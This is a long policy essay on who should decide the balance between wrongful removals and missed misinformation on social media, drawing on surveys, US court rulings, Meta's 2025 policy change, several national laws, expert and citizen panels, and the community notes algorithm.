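Other international surveys cover more countries but are less informative about misinformation. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research organisation at Vanderbilt University, combined answers to eight questions into an index of support for free speech in 33 countries. The newest survey, in October 2024, had more than 52,000 respondents, according to Latham. Support ranged from 54% to 88%. It was highest in Scandinavia, Hungary and Venezuela, and lowest in Muslim-majority countries and the Global South.

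Citizens of Hungary and Venezuela had much less freedom of expression than they wanted. Perhaps people value free speech more when they distrust those who would restrict it, which would fit Schauer's argument. But across the 33 countries, support for free speech was generally higher where people already had more of it, so distrust can't be the whole explanation.

The United States fell from third place in the index in 2021 to ninth, one of the three largest drops in support for free speech. The index covers general attitudes to censorship and tolerance of sensitive statements, such as insults to the flag or to a religion. Americans had become less tolerant of some of these statements, which doesn't mean that they had become keener to remove misinformation.

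Pew Research Center's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025) covers 35 countries, most of them surveyed in early 2024 and the United States in early 2025. In the median country, 59% of adults said it was very important that people can say what they want without censorship, and 55% said the same about using the internet. But people may disagree about what counts as censorship. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, most Republicans considered it censorship to remove a false headline, and most Democrats did not. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore both tell Pew that freedom from censorship is very important, even if only the Republican objects to removing misinformation.

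### Who people want in charge, and how wording changes the answer

When the Munich and Oxford researchers asked who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe, 35% of respondents chose the platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments. Of the three, support for governments varied most by country. It was 37% in Germany and France, compared with 14% in Slovakia.

Companies had a larger lead in the 2021 survey by The Future of Free Speech, which Skaaning and Krishnarajan describe in Justitia's *Who cares about free speech* (2021). In two thirds of the 33 countries, the most popular choice was for social media companies to regulate content on their own. In the rest, it was for companies and governments to do it together. Facebook helped pay for the publication, but Justitia, the think tank that published it, took sole responsibility for the content.

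The answers also changed when the researchers linked regulation to fake news or to the repression of free speech. Both descriptions can be fair, since the same rule may stop someone from promoting a fake cure and also silence a doctor. But whoever writes the question influences which of these effects people have in mind when they answer.

Even the order of the options can affect people's choices. When Atreja and colleagues listed reduced distribution before labels, raters chose it 29% of the time, compared with 25% when labels came first. Labels were more popular in both versions. But this small shift is about half as large as the effect of severe harm on removals in the conjoint study, so small differences between surveys deserve little weight.

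Opinions about the government's role also change over time. According to a Pew survey that Kozyreva and colleagues cite, more Americans in 2021 than in 2018 wanted the government to restrict false information online. The presidency changed hands between those years, but much else happened too, including the start of a pandemic.

### How many mistakes would people accept?

The results described here don't show how many mistaken removals people would accept for each correct one. Kozyreva's respondents already knew that the posts were false or misleading. Atreja's raters faced real uncertainty, but they judged one article at a time and never saw how many accurate articles a policy would catch by mistake.

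Researchers could ask about this directly by showing people the two thresholds from the 10,000-post example and asking which they prefer. The lower threshold catches 22 more false medical claims but removes 18 more innocent posts, so anyone who prefers it is treating a wrongful removal as less than about 1.2 times as bad as a miss (22/18). Asking the same people about other pairs of thresholds could narrow the range further. Researchers could also use a conjoint design, varying the topic and the number of acceptable posts removed, to test whether people accept more mistakes when a falsehood is more dangerous.

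A survey would need to present mistakes carefully, because precision and the false-positive rate give such different impressions of the same mistakes. A critic and a company could each probably get the answer they wanted by choosing which figure to show. Showing people the actual numbers of posts removed and missed would be fairer. The researchers would also need enough respondents from groups that experience unusually many mistakes, such as speakers of languages the software handles badly, because a national average mostly reflects people who have never lost a post.

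## Should companies or governments set the trade-off?

The public is almost evenly split over who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe. In practice, companies set the thresholds for removing posts, and governments try to change them through laws, fines and private conversations. Companies can claim the right to decide because they own the platforms, and governments can claim it because they were elected, but both also gain or lose from moderation in ways unrelated to how harmful a post is.

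### Ownership and editorial freedom

In 2021 Texas tried to take part of the choice away from companies with a law that forbids the largest platforms to remove, demote or label a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a US Supreme Court majority concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing this ban against feeds such as Facebook's News Feed, because the First Amendment protects a company's choice of what to show there.

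The majority compared platforms to newspapers, which choose the articles on their opinion pages, and to parade organisers, who choose who may march. The majority thought the comparison held even though platforms accept nearly everything, because the organisers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade had also welcomed almost everybody, and in 1995 the Court still let them exclude a gay and lesbian group.

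Texas's law would have shifted the trade-off far toward leaving posts up. The majority noted that the law would stop platforms from disfavoring posts for discouraging vaccination, recommending phony treatments or making false claims of election fraud. The removal threshold for such falsehoods would in effect rise to 1. Texas wanted a better balance of views, but the majority held that a state may not override private editorial choices for that purpose.

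The Court sent the Texas case back to the lower courts, along with a similar one from Florida, because those courts had not examined everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages. It did not strike the Texas law down. A year later, CCIA, a technology trade association on the companies' side, was still arguing about the law's full reach in its *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

The protection may also be narrower than it appears. McBrien (2024) argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that it mainly covers a platform's choices in enforcing its own content rules. The majority declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human would have made an expressive choice if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool work out what that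 meant. Meta's switch to language models makes the question more pressing, although a company that gives the model detailed written rules still makes most of the choices itself.

Ownership is a weaker argument that companies ought to decide than they might like. The majority protected editorial choices, fair or unfair, so a platform may have the right to choose a foolish threshold, just as a newspaper has the right to print a foolish opinion page.

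A better moral argument for letting companies decide is that they can offer different thresholds to people with different values. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling about visas, describes how far platforms already differ. X leaves up graphic media if users label it and don't display it prominently. Bluesky sets a minimum standard and lets users subscribe to independent labelling services, which determine much of what is hidden, blurred or flagged for each user. Someone who considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as a miss could use one service, and someone who considers a miss four times as bad as a wrongful removal could use another. Under a single national threshold, at least one of them would have to accept a trade-off they disagree with.

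Facebook and YouTube have more than two billion users each, which makes them hard to leave and gives a few executives unusual power over what people read. Being able to choose a platform also protects only the person choosing. If parents replace their daughter's chemotherapy with tea because of misinformation they found online, she had no say in which site they used.

Governments can make it easier for people to leave a platform, and doing so doesn't require judging any posts. The Supreme Court mentioned competition law as one lawful way to protect people's access to many sources of information. More competition would weaken the objection about concentrated power, but it would not help the child.

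### Meta's change of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced a new balance between the two errors. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Zuckerberg said the company would replace its outside fact-checkers in the United States with community notes and drop several rules, including some on immigration and gender. Its filters would search only for illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything.

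Only the demand for more confidence raises the threshold. Waiting for reports means the platform never assesses some posts, however obvious the violation. Dropping a rule stops removals that Zuckerberg considered unjustified, but it also changes what counts as a mistake, because a post that used to break the rule can no longer appear in Meta's figures as a missed violation.

Zuckerberg openly called the change a tradeoff and accepted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for removing fewer innocent people's posts and accounts, but he didn't estimate either quantity. To show that Meta was making too many mistakes, he said that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people, but as with Masnick's multiplication, a large total doesn't show that the rate is too high.

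Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) states that the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Outside organisations still help Meta identify such content. A post telling people to drink bleach should easily qualify for removal. A post recommending a harmless herbal tea is a harder case, because the danger is that a patient will give up treatment, perhaps weeks later.

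Zuckerberg's own explanation supports most of the critics' case against company control. He said Meta had tried to address the concerns of news organisations that warned about misinformation after Trump's first victory, in 2016. He then described the recent elections as "a cultural tipping point" towards speech. So by his account, politics helped push Meta's policy in one direction and then the other. Nothing he said suggests that the company had found false cures less dangerous, or wrongful removals more harmful, than it used to think.

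A company would hardly be more democratic if it ignored a change in public opinion, and Zuckerberg may sincerely have believed that the old policy went too far. But most of Meta's users live outside the United States and had no vote in American elections. EFF hoped that Meta would apply its looser restrictions uniformly, not just to contentious American topics. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg’s “updated” recipe for Meta* condemned the change as a retreat from the company's human rights commitments.

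Meta has been more cautious about replacing fact-checkers abroad. In late 2025 it asked its Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded community notes, suggesting factors such as a lack of press freedom or low digital literacy. Meta accepted the Board's main recommendation only in part, and by June 2026 it had not announced where it would introduce the notes next. Consulting outsiders gives the company better advice, but Meta still decides whether to follow it. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other owners can't outvote him.

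Commercial motives are a problem even for a well-meaning company, because its losses can be much smaller than the public's. A patient may die because of a fake cure that costs the platform nothing, and a volunteer may lose her sewing group while the platform loses a few cents of advertising. If the company weighs just its own losses, its W and M will match the public's only by chance.

### What governments can add, and what they stand to gain

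An elected legislature can publicly debate how much weight to give each error, write its choice into law and answer for it at the next election. Courts can check whether officials followed the law. They can also demand that a company explain decisions it would never explain to ordinary users, as Brazil's electoral court did in the dispute over Lula's accounts. A legislature also represents people who don't use a platform but may suffer from what others read there.

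The main danger is that officials will judge claims about themselves. Suppose removing a critical post benefits an official by E, because it spares the government embarrassment. The official gets this benefit whether the criticism is false or true. Removal then looks worthwhile when

p × M + E > (1 − p) × W

which gives a threshold of

p > (W − E) / (W + M)

If W and M are both 1 and the official gains nothing (E = 0), the threshold is 0.5. If E is 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2. Once E reaches 1, the official wants to remove even a post that is certainly true.

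This can happen without corruption. A health minister who believes in the current advice will easily see criticism of it as a danger to patients. In April 2020, that minister might have thought the doctor's post about masks was wrong and harmful, and been glad to see it removed.

Companies can also benefit from removing criticism of themselves, but they have less power than governments, so it makes sense to be stricter about what governments may do. Not every law on misinformation, however, lets officials decide what is true.

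### Who decides under four different laws

The table compares three legal systems now in operation with an Australian bill that failed.

| | Who first judges a post | Who can review the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform on appeal, independent dispute bodies and courts | In force |
| Singapore's POFMA | A government minister | The minister, then the High Court | In force |
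| Brazil's 2025 Supreme Court ruling | Usually the platform, but a court for defamation | Courts | Applies until Congress legislates |
| Australia's 2024 bill | The platform, under codes or standards | A regulator would have overseen the system | Withdrawn in November 2024 |

Singapore gives officials the most direct role. Under its Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) of 2019, any minister can act against a false statement of fact if the minister considers doing so to be in the public interest. The Act's definition of the public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. A minister can therefore judge a claim about the government's own performance and treat damage to the government's reputation as a reason to act.

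The author can ask the minister to reconsider and then appeal to the High Court, for example on the ground that the statement is true or is an opinion. But the Act does not allow an appeal on the ground that the order did not serve the public interest. The author normally has to comply in the meantime.

Under POFMA, ministers usually order a correction, which leaves the original claim up beside the government's reply. Readers can see what the government objects to and judge its reasons, which they can't do when a company quietly demotes a post. This is an advantage over much private moderation, but a correction order may still discourage a critic of the government from posting again.

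The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, leaves national laws and other EU laws to determine which content is unlawful, and doesn't itself make falsehood illegal. Platforms must give users reasons for restrictions and a way to appeal. The largest platforms must also assess risks to elections, public health and freedom of expression, and take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

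This lets the company choose the initial threshold but allows a public authority to question it. The Act sets no acceptable number of wrongful removals, so a platform can't be sure which balance will satisfy the Commission. In December 2025 the Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules, so the fine is little guide to how many falsehoods or wrongful removals the Commission would tolerate.

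Under a 2014 Brazilian law, platforms were generally liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court ruled that this did not protect people's rights enough. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful content if they ignore a complaint about it. They face stricter duties for paid posts, bot networks and a list of serious offences, including attacks on democracy.

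However, the Brazilian court kept the requirement of a court order for defamation, so a politician who wants an accusation removed must still persuade a judge. A false claim about a cure is not unlawful merely because it is false, and election misinformation comes under separate rules. The ruling's effect on misinformation therefore depends largely on which falsehoods Brazilian law already forbids.

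Australia's 2024 bill would have defined misinformation more broadly, as verifiably false or misleading content that was reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The communications regulator could have approved industry codes or imposed standards, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide turnover, but would have had no general power to order the removal of individual posts. An earlier draft had exempted content authorised by the government, so the rules would have applied to the government's critics but not to its own false statements. The government dropped this exemption, but withdrew the bill in November 2024 because the Senate would not pass it.

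Of these systems, the EU's does the most to separate public control from official judgments about truth. A government can require explanations, appeals and evidence about errors without having a minister decide whether masks work. But it can't avoid influencing the trade-off, because once a regulator fines a platform for doing too little, the company has a new reason to remove doubtful posts.

### How fines move the threshold

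Suppose a platform cares only about its own costs. Let F be what it expects to pay if it leaves up an unlawful post, and L what it expects to lose if it removes a lawful one. It will remove a post when

p > L / (L + F)

Here p is the probability that the post is unlawful. If F is €99 and L is €1, the threshold is 1%, so the platform will remove even a post that is 98% likely to be lawful. The public may consider the two mistakes equally bad and want a threshold of 50%. A legislature could achieve that by reducing the expected fine to €1 or by making each wrongful removal cost the platform another €98.

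Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is the best-known test of this prediction. From January 2018 it required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within a week. Companies faced fines of up to €50 million if their systems for handling complaints failed, but no matching fine for removing lawful speech. The law covered existing crimes such as incitement and defamation, not misinformation in general.

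Within days, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine Titanic over a parody of a far-right politician. The case became a symbol of over-removal, though Twitter could have made the same mistake under its own rules.

In their first reports under the law, covering the first half of 2018, Facebook and YouTube left up most of what users complained about. Facebook removed 362 of 1,704 posts (21%), and YouTube removed about 27% of roughly 215,000 items. Because the fines were for systematic failures, a single miss may have added very little to F.

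These figures can't rule out over-removal either. Facebook checked reported posts against its own rules first, so it could remove a lawful post without relying on the German law. It also left many complaints out of its report, and German authorities fined it €2 million for this in 2019. Neither company's removal rate shows how many of the removed posts were lawful.

A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube. It judged that 99.7% of those in its German Facebook sample were lawful, but the figure was also about 95% in Sweden, which had no law equivalent to Germany's. The study couldn't establish whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Platforms also forbid a lot of lawful content, including spam, so a high share of lawful comments among those deleted doesn't show that fear of fines caused the deletions.

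NetzDG gave companies a reason to err towards removal, but researchers haven't established how many lawful posts they removed because of it. In 2021 Germany required platforms to let users contest decisions, which gave them slightly more reason to avoid wrongful removals. The Digital Services Act has since replaced most of NetzDG.

American law creates different incentives. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what users post and for removing posts in good faith, so their losses come mostly from users and advertisers. The Texas law would raise L by letting users sue over removals based on viewpoint, without adding a penalty for leaving up a fake cure.

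Brazil's ruling raises F as soon as somebody complains, whereas under the old system a platform could safely wait for a judge. That should help people harmed by unlawful posts, but it also makes false complaints more effective. A platform that receives thousands of complaints may find it cheaper to remove the posts than to investigate. How often this happens in Brazil will depend partly on how judges treat honest mistakes.

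### Pressure without a law

Officials can also change a platform's threshold by informally threatening to punish it for leaving certain posts up. Such a threat raises F, as a fine does, but the public may never learn about it, and nobody has to show a court that the posts were unlawful.

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and a group of social media users accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. White House officials had urged platforms, publicly and privately, to do more about vaccine misinformation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent them examples of false posts. A district court ordered many officials to stop pressing platforms to remove protected speech, and an appeals court upheld a narrower order.

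In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court reversed that order without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown a substantial risk that these officials would soon cause a platform to restrict their posts. It accepted that the government had played a part in some moderation decisions. But platforms also had their own reasons to moderate, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before most of the disputed conversations with officials.

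The case shows how hard it is to trace a removal to its cause. Facebook was already deleting posts about false cures in January 2020. If a White House official complained about similar posts a year later and Facebook then removed them, the complaint might have changed the decision or made no difference, and even Facebook's staff might not have known which.

After Trump returned to office, the government no longer wanted to defend the previous administration's conduct. One of the doctors who had sued became head of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant in the case. In March 2026 the two sides settled through a consent decree (US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, *Missouri v. Biden Consent Decree*), which Judge Terry Doughty accepted (Cowboy State Daily, *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) also settled a related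 case brought by Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. once led.

For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening to punish five platforms unless they suppress protected speech. It protects only the content of the people and states that sued. Officials may still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong, as long as they don't combine this with a threat. If they violate the decree, the court can only order them to withdraw their statements and declare them void.

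The consent decree contains no finding that the Biden administration censored anybody. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, argues that the new administration and the plaintiffs wanted to endorse the same account. That makes the decree weak evidence about what happened in 2021. But the earlier Supreme Court ruling doesn't clear the Biden officials, because the Court didn't decide whether they had censored anyone.

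A separate settlement in April 2026 went further. According to DiResta, the State Department agreed not to fund or promote tools intended to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. Two conservative publications, The Federalist and The Daily Wire, had sued over the department's support for two companies that had rated them as unreliable. No court had decided whether the government was responsible for those ratings.

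The distinction between information and threats is sensible. An election office often knows better than a platform where people should vote, and forbidding all contact would cause platforms to miss misinformation they could have caught. But a polite request from someone who can open an investigation may feel like a threat. Publishing such requests would help outsiders judge them and would let the person who wrote a disputed post reply.

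### Visa restrictions on people who work in moderation

Officials can also press for less moderation. In 2020, after a platform attached a fact-check to one of Trump's posts about postal voting, he ordered federal agencies to review how platforms restricted speech. In 2023, a Republican-led House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation. The Observatory later lost its funding and closed under pressure from the investigation and private lawsuits.

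In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government considered responsible for censoring Americans. The original examples mostly involved foreign states using their power, for example to threaten arrests or fine American platforms. In July the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues. But in December it told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or combating misinformation. If an applicant had, officers were to try to establish that the applicant was ineligible.

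Later that month Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk that X could face penalties if it didn't curb illegal content. The other four led private organisations. Imran Ahmed's group published research on hate and disinformation and pressed advertisers to act on it, Clare Melford's rated news sites for disinformation risk, and the one led by Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg helped victims of online abuse. Ahmed was already a lawful permanent resident, and Rubio determined that the government could deport him.

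The policy's supporters have a serious concern that if a foreign regulator frightens an American platform into changing its rules worldwide, Americans may have posts removed because of a law they had no vote on. On July 14, 2026, the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in preventing foreign officials from using state power in this way. But it noted that the State Department had reportedly looked for evidence that EU countries were misusing the Digital Services Act to censor online content and had found none.

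The government's lawyers told Chief Judge James Boasberg that people who only argued for more moderation had nothing to fear. But they couldn't connect the targeted researchers and charity leaders to any foreign government's use of power. Boasberg also pointed out that a foreigner who campaigned for less moderation faced no comparable risk. He concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating against one side of a public debate.

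The preliminary ruling suspended the whole policy, not just its use against members of the coalition that had sued, while the case continued. Boasberg did not decide whether the government could exclude or deport any particular person, and he did not forbid action against foreign officials who force American platforms to suppress speech.

The policy had already discouraged people from studying platforms. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, suspended its events in the United States, and some of its members narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public. Researchers founded the coalition in 2022 after Meta demanded that two New York University academics abandon a study of how disinformation spread on its service. If companies and governments can both deter this kind of research, the public will know less about the errors either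 makes.

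## Should experts or citizens set the trade-off?

An oncologist can judge whether a herbal tea cures cancer far better than a company executive or a government minister can, and usually has less to gain from silencing anyone. These are reasons to let experts set the trade-off, but the trade-off also depends on how bad it is to silence somebody who was right, which medical training doesn't cover.

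### What experts can settle

In the threshold formula, experts can estimate p, the probability that a post is misinformation, and the factual part of M, the harm that a correct removal averts. Epidemiologists might estimate that a tougher rule on fake cures would prevent two deaths a year and wrongly remove 50,000 posts. But they can't determine from epidemiology whether that trade-off is worthwhile. A doctor may feel strongly that it is and a librarian that it isn't, and neither could prove the other wrong with data. The doctor's view may also reflect having met patients harmed by false cures but probably few people whose posts were removed.

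Expert estimates can also have values built into them. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* gives the example of a 1996 study of global health, which drew attention to mental illness by attributing 10.5% of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. Its researchers counted healthy years lost in middle life more heavily than those lost in infancy or old age, and present losses more heavily than future ones. Without those two choices, the figure falls to 5.6%. A platform that used the study to estimate the harm of false claims about depression would also adopt the researchers' values, probably without noticing.

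Fact-checkers face a similar difficulty. Stewart (2021) argues in *Detecting Fake News* that they need to agree on what they are looking for and have a reliable way to recognise it. At the time, the fact-checking site Snopes investigated anything that might mislead people, while Facebook exempted satire and opinion. Users who expect a platform to check more than it does may take unlabelled falsehoods for the truth, while those who expect it to check less may feel patronised or censored.

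Some cases remain hard even with an agreed target. A fact-checker can find out whether a politician said a sentence. But in 2019, when the presidential candidate Beto O'Rourke proposed ending tax exemptions for religious organisations that opposed same-sex marriage, a National Review headline said he wanted to "Oppress Church With State". Nobody can rate that headline true or false without deciding what counts as oppression. Stewart finds the same problem with half-truths and with questions on which experts disagree. She doesn't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, and plenty of claims, including the one about the tea, don't raise this problem.

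Citizens can do some of the checking. Wack and colleagues review earlier research which found that politically balanced groups of as few as twelve ordinary people could rate news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. Headlines are easier to check than claims about virology or oncology, so this finding supports letting the public help check the news but not letting it overrule specialists in those fields.

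### The pandemic record

Before 2020, the large platforms mostly refused to remove posts just for being false. They justified an exception for COVID-19 by arguing that false claims about the virus could lead directly to physical harm, and that bodies such as the World Health Organization could say which claims were false (Douek, 2025, *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation*). Zuckerberg said this made it easier to set policies that were "a little more black and white".

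The reversal on masks undermined the second justification. Platforms weakened the first by removing claims much less directly linked to physical harm, such as the theory that 5G phone networks spread the virus. Douek points out that people who set fire to a phone mast because of that theory know they are destroying property. People who swallow a fake cure have a better claim to protection from the falsehood, because they don't know they are hurting themselves.

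For about four months, until late May 2021, Facebook also banned the claim that the virus was man-made, but Twitter and YouTube did not. Facebook's reversal didn't show that the claim was true, although critics often cite the ban as a case of experts getting the facts wrong. The ban was open to objection even if the experts were right to doubt the claim. M, the harm of wrongly leaving the claim up, was probably small, because believing that a laboratory made the virus doesn't lead anyone to take a dangerous medicine. W, the harm of wrongly removing it, was large, because citizens needed to discuss whether a laboratory or a government was to blame. If W was more than 19 times M, even 95% confidence that the claim was false would not have justified removal. Someone who feared that the claim would encourage attacks on Asian people would put M higher, but virologists have no special knowledge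 of that risk either.

The platforms later retreated. Twitter dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, and in August 2024 Zuckerberg told a congressional committee that Meta had made choices it wouldn't make today. Douek thinks the platforms' overreach made it easier for politicians to portray moderation as partisan, which reduced users' trust in it and so made it less effective. She also describes the backlash as a deliberate political project, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes the platforms made. She concedes that they may have had no good option while people feared that false claims were causing deaths.

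Douek would have platforms intervene only when a false claim has a clear connection to a specific, concrete harm. That would give experts the narrower task of judging whether the connection exists. Somebody would still have to decide how much harm justifies intervening.

### Whose values should count?

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about inductive risk. If scientists need values to decide how much evidence is enough, whose values should they use? Schroeder considers two popular answers inadequate. One is for scientists to disclose their values, but most readers can't work out how different values would have changed a complicated result. The other is for people to rely on scientists who share their outlook, but then each political side would have its own science.

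Schroeder instead proposes that scientists base their main results on democratic values, meaning those of the public or its representatives. They may add a second analysis based on other values. Surveys, referendums or citizen panels could identify the public's values. Someone would then "filter" out illegitimate ones, such as racist values, and "launder" those that rest on false beliefs.

Laundering would matter a lot for misinformation. A woman who believes in the herbal tea may oppose removing posts about it because she thinks they save lives. We would learn more about her values by asking what a platform should do about a cure she knows is useless. But whoever does the laundering has to decide which beliefs are false. In early April 2020, for example, an official might have discounted the views of everyone who thought masks worked.

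The philosopher Kristen Intemann gives the public a role at an earlier stage. On her account, value judgements in research are legitimate when they promote aims that the public has democratically endorsed. One advantage here is that people can endorse an aim without understanding the software that serves it. But most people would endorse both preventing deaths from fake cures and letting patients speak freely, and the threshold depends on how much of one they would give up for the other. Korf, in *Respecting Public Investment in Science Through Criteria for Legitimate Non-Epistemic Value Influence*, examines four interpretations of democratic endorsement and finds problems with all of them. *Climate skepticism and the new demarcation problem*, however, applies Intemann's approach to the work of John Christy, a climatologist who disputes the consensus on global warming, and judges the approach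 more effective than a rival one.

Le Bihan (2023), in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, objects that in a polarised society, democratic values are just the winning side's values. Montana's elected governor appoints the commissioners who manage the state's wolves, and the public takes an active part in their hearings. Yet the state's scientific models treat wolves as interchangeable members of a stock to be hunted. People who value particular wolves and their packs can reasonably conclude that this science doesn't serve them, even if its origins are democratic. Le Bihan adds that democracies have ignored some groups for generations, as when the federal government ran a bison reserve on land it had taken from the Salish and Kootenai tribes. She doubts that filtering out prejudice, giving minorities extra weight or encouraging deliberation would solve these problems.

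Her objections give strong reason to doubt that everyone would trust a democratically chosen threshold. They are a weaker objection to the public's right to choose one, since people who lose an election can accept the result without trusting the winner. De Melo-Martín, another philosopher of science, argues that avoiding imposing values on people is a good reason to separate legitimate from illegitimate influences, but that concern about public trust is not. A public vote imposes values on the people who lose it, but a threshold chosen by a company's staff imposes values on everyone outside that staff.

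Schroeder accepts that where opinion clusters around two poles, there may be two sets of democratic values. A scientist can publish an analysis for each, but a platform can't both remove a post and leave it up. Some values may also be unacceptable even if a majority holds them. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder considers a scientist who invites the public to decide and then finds its values morally objectionable. The paper's subtitle, *When Scientists Should Ignore the Public*, implies that scientists should sometimes do so.

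### Majorities and citizen panels

The simplest way to involve citizens is to follow the majority in a survey. Kozyreva and colleagues claimed only that their conjoint study could inform the design of transparent moderation rules, not that platforms should do whatever most respondents chose. Their caution seems right, because a majority can choose a rule whose mistakes fall mostly on other people, such as speakers of a language that the software handles badly. A cap on any group's share of the mistakes would protect them only if the majority couldn't vote to remove it.

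Panels of randomly chosen citizens might reach more considered decisions. In 2021 Aviv Ovadya, a technology policy researcher, proposed that platforms give contentious questions to such panels. Members would hear from experts and affected groups and discuss the options before making recommendations. Unlike most survey respondents, they would have time to consider how many acceptable posts a rule would remove. They would also be harder to lobby than a company's managers, since nobody knows in advance who they will be.

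Meta has tried something similar. In 2022 it had about 250 Facebook users discuss how the platform should treat misleading posts about climate change. It then held a Community Forum on bullying in virtual reality, with some 6,000 participants from 32 countries. Participants could only advise Meta, and the decision to change its approach to misinformation in January 2025 came from Zuckerberg.

A panel of citizens could choose between the lenient and strict settings in the million-post example after hearing from oncologists and people who had lost accounts. The citizens would then decide the trade-off, while relying on experts for the facts. But a random panel can easily leave out a small minority. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a panel of 100 people has about a 13% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, though somebody has to choose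 which groups get them. Panels are also too slow to assess a new rumour during an outbreak, so they are better suited to setting rules in advance.

### Why personal filters don't protect other people

Perhaps nobody needs to set the trade-off for everyone. Many platforms offer what *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) calls personal moderation, which lets users limit the unwanted posts in their own feeds. Users could choose a strict filter if they worry about fake cures, or turn it off if they worry more about censorship. Wrongly hiding a post from one user would do less harm than wrongly removing it, because other people could still see it.

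Schroeder gives the example of Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health. A study based on the public's values has declared a pesticide safe. Schroeder thinks Sally should accept that the government may permit the pesticide, but can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. A personal filter resembles Sally's decision about her garden as long as only the user bears the consequences. But if she used the pesticide and it drifted over the fence, her neighbours would have an interest in her decision too. Similarly, no setting on a sick child's own account would protect her from her parents' belief in the tea.

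The people most at risk may be the least likely to use a filter. Suppose 1,000 people would see the tea post and 50 of them would believe it. If 900 people turn on a filter that hides the post, but only 10 of the 50 potential believers do, the post loses 90% of its audience but only 20% of its believers. The platform also still sets the threshold for users who never open their settings, because it chooses the default.

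### How community notes decide

Community notes give citizens a say over individual posts. On X, volunteers write and rate the notes. People who usually disagree must find a note helpful, a requirement known as bridging.

The central score is the note intercept, which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses to measure how helpful notes are. In simplified form, the algorithm models each rating as

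rating = average level + rater's generosity + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model estimates people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, not from which party they say they support. The last term accounts for the approval a note gets because it pleases one side, and the intercept measures the approval that remains.

In a simple example, the first two terms are zero, a rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", and the two sides have viewpoints of −1 and +1. One note gets a 1 from all 90 raters on the first side and a 0 from all 10 on the second. Its average rating is 0.9, but its intercept is 0.5, because a slant of −0.5 accounts for the difference between the two sides. A second note averages 0.8 on each side, so it has no slant and an intercept of 0.8. If the cut-off is 0.6, X displays the second note but not the first, even though the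 first has a higher average rating.

When the two sides don't agree, the post stays up without a note, so the rule withholds some accurate notes to avoid displaying wrong ones. Suppose each side independently approves 60% of accurate notes and 20% of wrong ones. If X required only one side's approval, it would display 84% of the accurate notes and 36% of the wrong ones, compared with 36% and 4% if it required both. With 100 notes of each kind, requiring both would therefore block 32 more wrong notes but lose 48 accurate ones. The stricter rule would be worth adopting only if displaying a wrong note were at least 1.5 times as bad as failing to display an accurate one.

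X's staff made that choice when they designed the algorithm. Volunteers decide which notes pass, but the company decides how much agreement a note needs. The minimum numbers of ratings also favour not showing a note. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a note effectively needs 10 ratings before X can class it as helpful, but only 5 to be classed as not helpful.

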